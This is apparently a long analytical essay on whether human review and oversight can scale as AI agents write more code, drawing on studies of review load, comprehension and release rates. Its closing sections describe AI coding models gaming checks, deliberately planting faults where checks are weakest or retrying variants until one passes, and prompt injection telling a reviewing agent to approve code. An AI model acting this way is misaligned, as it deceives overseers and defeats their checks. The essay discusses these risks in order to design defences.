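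The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as something to test. AI may have written some of the posts, and people with strong opinions write more of them. The theory's central claim is that a team's expertise and review process determine whether AI helps or harms, so it doesn't predict inevitable decline. Review habits can also improve. In the researchers' own GitHub data, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. The data don't show how closely people read the pull requests, and the trend conflicts with the habituation that Yu and colleagues found among individual reviewers.

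### Compilers, libraries and explanations on demand

Programmers have long relied on code they don't read. A compiler turns their program into machine instructions that almost nobody inspects, and a typical program uses libraries whose code its developers have never read. If that is acceptable, perhaps people can also stop reading the code that AI agents write.

A compiler must follow a fixed language definition. Suppose a developer writes a condition that allows a restore only when the user's ID equals the owner's. Different compilers may produce different instructions for it, but every correct compiler produces a program that blocks restores by anyone else. If the program allows such a restore, the compiler has a bug, which anyone can show by comparing the program with the definition. The developer can therefore reason about the program by reading its source.

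An agent given the request "let people restore deleted notes" isn't told whether people can restore notes that belong to someone else. Storey points out that AI fills such gaps and produces plausible results that may miss the intent. One agent might add an owner check and another might not, and the rules of English don't make either program wrong. A reviewer can learn what a compiler was told to do by reading the source code, but somebody has to find out which choice the agent made, and rereading the request won't show it.

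The comparison between AI-generated code and a compiler's output becomes fairer as the request becomes more exact. If a team has a complete formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it, the code is much like a compiler's output, and people can reasonably leave it unread. Few features of ordinary software come close to meeting that standard.

Libraries are a closer match, because people also wrote them from imprecise ideas. But a popular library has documentation, maintainers who can answer questions and thousands of other users who may find a fault first. The restore function has only the note-taking team to explain it and find its faults. The team can give its code some of a library's advantages with a clear interface, tests and a named maintainer. Latif and colleagues also found that developers understood code better if they had written it or if it followed a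 shared team convention, while seniority made little difference. Consistent structure may therefore help people understand code that none of them wrote.

Another reply is that nobody needs to remember how code works if a model can explain it on request. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested whether AI assistance helps people understand code. Participants scored 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, and their reaction times, a measure of mental workload, were 11.2% longer with AI. Scores were high in both conditions, which left little room for improvement, so the assistant might help more with harder code.

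Explanations on demand also help only if someone knows there is something to ask. A developer who has never heard of the search index won't ask whether a deleted note stays in it. A model can describe what the nightly erasure job does, but if no record explains the 30 days, it can only guess at the reason. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than admitting ignorance.

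### Which remedies have evidence

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and collected many proposed remedies. Hardly any of the remedies come with measurements, but the experiments give some indication of which are likely to work.

Before a change can merge, some practitioners want its author to explain how it normally works, how it could fail and why they chose this approach. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for explanations as they worked scored well, but Balepur and colleagues found low comprehension among the six students who asked the agent to explain the codebase. People may learn less from receiving an explanation than from having to produce one. A written explanation is weak evidence that the author understands the change, because the agent can write it. A reviewer can learn more by asking the author in person about a specific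 case, such as what happens if two people delete notes with the same title.

**Comprehension questions.** An agent can quiz the author and block the change until the answers are right. Balepur and colleagues showed that a model can write such questions about a person's own code, and almost all the ones they checked were valid. But they used the quiz to measure understanding and didn't test whether taking it improves understanding or prevents faults. Their "what would happen" questions didn't separate the two groups at all, so the choice of questions matters. The students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well, so asking authors which parts they don't understand might be an easy first step. People would probably answer less honestly, though, if admitting ignorance delayed their work.

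A plan saved with the code can preserve the reason for a choice, including the alternatives the team rejected. Storey recommends recording reasons when people make the decision, because they are hard to recover later. Saved plans don't directly address the loss of skill or shared understanding, since a team can store hundreds of plans that nobody reads. Storey also warns against letting AI produce all the documentation, because the team may then appear to understand a system that it doesn't.

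**Parts reserved for close human work.** One practitioner in the review lists authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations as areas that need strong human ownership. Having people write such code themselves is the remedy with the best experimental support, because participants found the most faults in code they had written. It also takes the most time. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took 1.7 times as long to write code alone as with the chat, so doing 5% of a project's work that way would add only about 3.5% to the total time. If an agent is ten times faster than a person, the same 5% would add 45%. The benefit may also fade, because participants looked for faults soon after writing the code and reported that they recognised from memory 59% of the faults they found. A team would have to keep working on the reserved code to stay familiar with it.

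Reading an agent's edits closely is a compromise that takes less effort than writing the code. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. But the first group had only seven people, who already knew more about web programming. They still scored below the average chatbot user, so reading code may not fully replace writing it.

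### Accountability for code nobody can explain

A model can't be responsible for the restore function, so responsibility stays with the developer who submits it and the person who approves it. That arrangement depends on at least one of them understanding the change. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review no longer think it's safe to assume that developers understand the code they submit.

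If a stranger restores somebody's private note, the team needs someone who can work out what happened, identify which other notes might be affected and prevent a repeat. An approver who never understood the function can accept the blame, but can't do this work any faster than a colleague who has never seen the code. One practitioner described a fix that takes ten minutes when someone understands the system and four hours when nobody does. Those times are illustrative, but the notes stay exposed until the fix is finished.

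Holding people responsible can still improve their behaviour beforehand. *3100 Opinions on Code Review* theorises that reviewers look more carefully when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. This can only work if reviewers have time to look and the authority to reject a change. A manager who expects someone to approve 50 large changes a day has decided to leave them unread, and shares responsibility for any defects that get through.

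An approval can be meaningful even if the approver can't explain every line. An engineer who signs off a bridge relies on other people's calculations and tests, but knows which ones and who did them. A code approval could be equally specific: "I read the restore function and the test with a second user, but not the changes to the page layout." Colleagues would then know what each person checked and whom to ask about it. A change has not had a human review if the approver can't name anything they examined closely enough to explain.

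## Whether human oversight can keep up with more code

An approver who can name what they examined needs time to examine it, and a team doesn't gain hours when its agents get faster. Human oversight scales if escaped harm stays within a set limit while the volume of code grows and the hours people spend on oversight do not. Escaped harm is the damage that escaped defects do. On average, it is the product of four numbers:

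changes × share of changes with a fault × share of faults that escape × harm per escaped fault

The note-taking service's limit should be a number of faults per month, however many changes the team makes, because its users are exposed to every fault. A company whose agents build ten separate products for ten groups of customers could reasonably accept ten times as many faults in total.

### What tenfold growth requires

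Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them contain a fault, and checks and reviewers miss 20% of those faults. Ten faults then reach users each month. If agents raise the number of changes to 10,000 and both percentages stay the same, 100 faults will reach users. To bring the number back to ten, checks and reviewers together must catch 98% of faults instead of 80%.

People can contribute less to that improvement as the number of changes grows. Suppose the original 20% of faults escaped because automated checks and review agents missed 40%, and people, who read every change, missed half of those. With ten times as many changes and the same hours, people can read only a tenth of the changes. The table shows the most faults that the automated checks and agents could then miss if no more than ten are to escape.

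| How people choose the tenth they read | Share of the remaining faults that people catch | Share of faults that checks and review agents can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 2.1% |
| With a risk score that puts 42.3% of faults in that tenth, as Meta's best did in 2024 | 21% | 2.5% |
| Perfectly, so that all the remaining faults are in that tenth | 50% | 4.0% |

Even with perfect selection of which changes people review, the share of faults that automated checks miss has to fall from 40% to 4%. Choosing well is still worthwhile, but most of the improvement has to come from better checks, fewer faults per change or fewer changes.

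Agents may not produce faults at the same rate as people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often agents' and people's pull requests were reverted in popular repositories. The odds of a revert were half the human level for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. If faults follow the same pattern, the share of faults that escape would have to fall to about 4% with the best agent and 1.5% with the worst. People may give agents easier, better-specified tasks, and the study could not separate the effect of those tasks from the quality of the agents' work.

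Making coding ten times faster speeds up delivery by much less than ten times. If coding takes 40% of delivery time, that share falls to 4% and the other 60% stays the same. Delivery then takes 64% as long, which makes it about 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The 40% may be too high. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites a Bain analysis in which writing and testing code take 25% to 35% of the total, which would make delivery only 1.29 to 1.46 times as fast. A company that wants more than this has to speed up or skip some of the other work, and review is an obvious candidate.

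### How much extra code reaches users

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes record numbers of commits. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests that September, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests grew about two and a half times in six months.

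*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of such growth turns into released software. The researchers combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. They chose matches from a year earlier because many developers who seemed not to have adopted AI in the same week could have been using it privately.

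The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of what developers would otherwise have produced |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last row leaves out agents that work alone. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. A fairer comparison uses only the agents that work alongside a developer. Adopting them raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so the increase still shrinks steeply between writing code and releasing it.

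Matching developers shows how adopting a tool affects a developer's own activity, if the matched developers' activity would otherwise have followed the same trend. Developers might adopt a tool just as they start a big project, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption, and as a further check they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

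The matching doesn't identify why the gains shrink. The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks because a model of software production fits the pattern. In the model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort at the current stage. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and this effort stays fixed, the current stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

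Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can substitute for effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative weight of 0.5, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten would raise it by about 26%, which is also the limit for unlimited code. In this model, faster code generation therefore soon stops helping unless people's later work speeds up too.

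Other explanations also fit. Developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often, or start experiments they never intend to release. Customers can also be a bottleneck. The number of new apps in the largest app stores grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The study also provides little evidence about software that companies build for internal use.

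### What happened to review

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) measured review more directly. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted coding agents at different times. This comparison shows the effect of adoption if early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without the agents. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, and that these delays had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

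Their August 2026 version covered 718 firms. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
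| Labour spent on coding (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review (estimate) | +43.4% |
| Finished work, counted as resolved tickets | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Reviewers also sent more work back. In the August version, the share of pull requests with requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article. Agents may be submitting worse drafts, or reviewers may be applying stricter rules. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about a new rule requiring senior approval of AI-generated code, introduced after such code had caused outages. The comparison between firms supports the claim that adopting agents lengthened reviews, but the claim that slow review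 holds back finished work rests partly on a model, as it does in Demirer and colleagues' study.

Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responded by reviewing code more carefully rather than rubber-stamping it, and the rise in requested changes supports that. But if the averages are comparable, labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357), so most of the extra delay was probably waiting time.

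These firms kept reported bugs steady while producing more code, but they did so by moving developers' time from coding to review. They can continue only while developers have coding time left to give up. Hiring won't quickly add reviewers either, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. The study has no data on production incidents, and its bug reports leave out any bugs that nobody noticed.

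*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one firm, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The firm roughly reached that goal ten months later. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

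The share of changes that people reverted stayed flat, which is reassuring about the quality of each change, but with twice as many changes, there were about twice as many reverts. He and colleagues describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on its use, so other firms may do worse.

Agents may not be the reason people review less thoroughly. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers before and after agent activity began in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Some broader change seems to have affected both groups, which also weakens the case that familiarity with agents explains the rise in approvals found by Yu and colleagues.

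### The dispute over ending human review

*The End of Code Review* proposes relieving the bottleneck by removing mandatory human review for most changes. Its main argument is that when people review AI-written code, the queue delays every change and the team gains no assurance. A person facing hundreds of plausible lines can't find subtle errors, so they approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Under the paper's proposal, an independent agent would review each change and involve a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk passes a threshold.

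The paper's position is less absolute than its title, because it still reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The note-taking team would therefore still have people approve the erasure job and perhaps the restore function. Meta's RADAR already merges some low-risk changes without a person reading them.

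The evidence for the argument is mixed. The results from He and colleagues fit the prediction of shallow approvals, but the reviewers Chen and Stratton studied asked for more changes after agents were introduced, which is hard to explain if they were only rubber-stamping. The paper calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, although Anthropic's service takes 20 minutes on average and a model can find different faults each time it runs. Requiring several agents to agree helps less when they miss the same bugs. The paper acknowledges another unsolved weakness, prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the code for the reviewing agent to approve it.

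StrongDM has gone further, replacing human review with hidden scenarios. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to the company's agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The best argument for a complete ban is that it removes the false comfort of human review. If nobody will read the code, the team has to put every rule it cares about into a scenario. It can then run those scenarios on 10,000 changes as easily as on 1,000, provided it pays for the computing. People spend their time deciding what the product should do, and that work may grow much more slowly than the code.

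A scenario tests only what somebody thought to include. If two people each restore their own note, the scenario passes even if the code never checks who owns the note. The team also needs a scenario in which one person tries to restore the other's note. A ban on reading code removes one way people might notice that this scenario is missing.

OWASP and Debian take the opposite position and require human review of every pull request, partly for security reasons. Their rule is most convincing for software that many other systems depend on, because a fault can spread to people who never had a chance to inspect the change. Since the rule has no exceptions, authors also can't avoid review by keeping a change below a risk threshold. A human reviewer who reads a comment with instructions to approve the code is more likely to be suspicious than to obey.

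The rule requires approval but doesn't ensure that reviewers read the code carefully. If the number of changes rises tenfold and reviewers' hours do not, reviewers have to skim or let the queue grow. If they let it grow, the rule limits how many changes go through.

Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that a team receiving more changes than it can review has to slow their arrival or turn some away. If 120 changes arrive each week and people can review 100, the backlog after a year is 1,040, and many of those changes will be too out of date to merge. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when Ronacher wrote. Pi, another open-source agent project, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people.

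A team can use its limit on escaped harm to decide how many changes to merge. In the earlier example, suppose better checks reduce the share of faults that escape from 20% to 5%. The team could then merge 4,000 changes a month and still have ten escaped faults (4,000 × 0.05 × 0.05), but it would have to turn away the other 6,000 until its checks improved further. The team doesn't have to assume that its tools will improve on schedule, but it does need rough estimates of the fault rate and the escape rate.

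A team that throttles changes loses whatever the rejected ones would have been worth. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review accelerates as fast as coding. The simulations don't forecast how much harm would get past review. Woodruff worries that companies will pursue the larger figure by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for the time to merge. Their statistics would look the same as if people had become better at reviewing. However, much of the extra code may be worth little, given how few additional releases and users Demirer and colleagues found.

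Ronacher doesn't expect throttling to solve the problem, and thinks that if code generation keeps accelerating, machines will have to review much of the code before a person sees it. But Ronacher believes a machine can't be accountable, and doesn't know how people would take responsibility for a system running at that speed.

### Whether front-loaded oversight scales

Front-loading could let a team accept more code without giving up human control, if machines check each change against what people decided beforehand. This scales only if the amount people must decide grows more slowly than the amount of code. People must also be able to state what they intend, the checks must capture that intent and be reliable, and people must be able to tell when the checks fail.

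Demirer and colleagues' figures give some support to the premise that intent grows more slowly than code. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their expected level, while the number of projects rose to 1.5 times its expected level. If people's decisions grow in proportion to the number of projects, their work has grown far less than the code. But at the company studied by He and colleagues, the additional pull requests were larger, and a larger share of them were features and bug fixes, which need more decisions than routine changes.

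Features also interact. Once the note-taking service offers shared notebooks, someone must decide who can restore a note that a colleague deleted. Ten features make 45 possible pairs, and 20 make 190. Most pairs need no rule, but someone has to identify the ones that do.

Reviewers might still have too much to read if they read specifications instead of code. If the code grew tenfold and its specification were a sixth as long, like Symphony's, reading the specification would take about 1.7 times as long as reading the original code did (10 ÷ 6). Reviewers could finish in the same hours as before only if they could safely skip part of the specification or if it grew more slowly than the code.

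People can state some of their intent quite easily, such as the rule "only the owner can restore a note", but they may not know what makes the recycle-bin page clear until they have used an unclear one. An agent can quickly build a rough version for them to try, but they still have to look at it, so some oversight has to happen after the code is written.

**Checks capture what people state.** Voria and colleagues could turn only 28% of projects' candidate instructions into accepted scripts. Tests, proofs and review agents can cover more, but losses at each step compound. If 90% of faults break a stated rule, 90% of those rules have a check, and a check works 90% of the time, the system catches 73% of faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Catching 98%, as the tenfold example requires, would mean raising each share to about 99.3%. Human reading and general-purpose review agents would catch some of the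 remaining faults, so the checks need not reach 98% alone, but each share would still have to be high.

Whether human oversight can keep up with more code depends partly on whether the checks are reliable. Agents now write many checks, and checks can fail like other code, as the healthcare platform's backup monitors did. Mutation testing takes little human time once it is set up, so it scales well, but it won't reveal a missing rule.

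**People can tell when the checks fail.** Users will complain within minutes if the search page stops loading, but a bug that lets strangers restore private notes may go unreported for months. Few organisations in the LeadDev survey track escaped defects, so many teams would struggle to know whether harm was still within the limit. Silent failures become even harder to recognise as people grow less familiar with the code.

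### Where the argument is weakest

For ordinary software, the weakest premise is that people can state their intent beforehand. Agents often misunderstand what people want, but most of the resulting mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. If the team tries the recycle bin and dislikes how it sorts notes, an agent can change the order. More faults might escape while the escaped harm stays within the limit, because the average fault does little damage. Front-loading has its best chance of scaling in this kind of software. Private data and permanent deletion need stricter treatment, even in an otherwise ordinary product.

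In critical systems, such as software that calculates drug doses, teams already state many requirements in detail and can justify the cost of proofs for the most important ones. Telling whether the checks have failed is harder, because even one missed fault may be intolerable. Suppose a hospital will accept a dangerous fault in at most one of every 10,000 changes. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, even reviewers who never missed a fault would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen changes and find no dangerous faults. By then, the hospital would probably have switched to a newer model with a different fault rate, so a good record can't justify removing people from review. A team could instead keep the volume low, prove narrow properties and require a person to read every change, as OWASP and Debian do.

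The earlier calculations treated faults as accidents, so they change if the model that writes the code may not share the reviewer's aims. It might put passing the checks ahead of doing the work or, in the worst case, try to insert a weakness. A model trying to get a fault through can put it where the checks are weakest, so the least secure assumption is that the checks are reliable. If they miss 2% of faults, the misses are independent, and the model can privately try 50 different versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and the reviewer will see only the version that passed.

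Most of the misconduct that researchers have found in coding agents looks like taking shortcuts rather than planting weaknesses. But peralice's results for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that tests may underestimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work. A review agent built on the same model as the coding agent could also share its aims, or follow instructions that the coding agent hid in the code.

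The team can rely less on the author's goodwill by using hidden scenarios, random audits and machine-checked proofs of statements that a person has read. It can also limit how often the author can run the checks and record every failed attempt, since 50 failures before a success should prompt someone to investigate.
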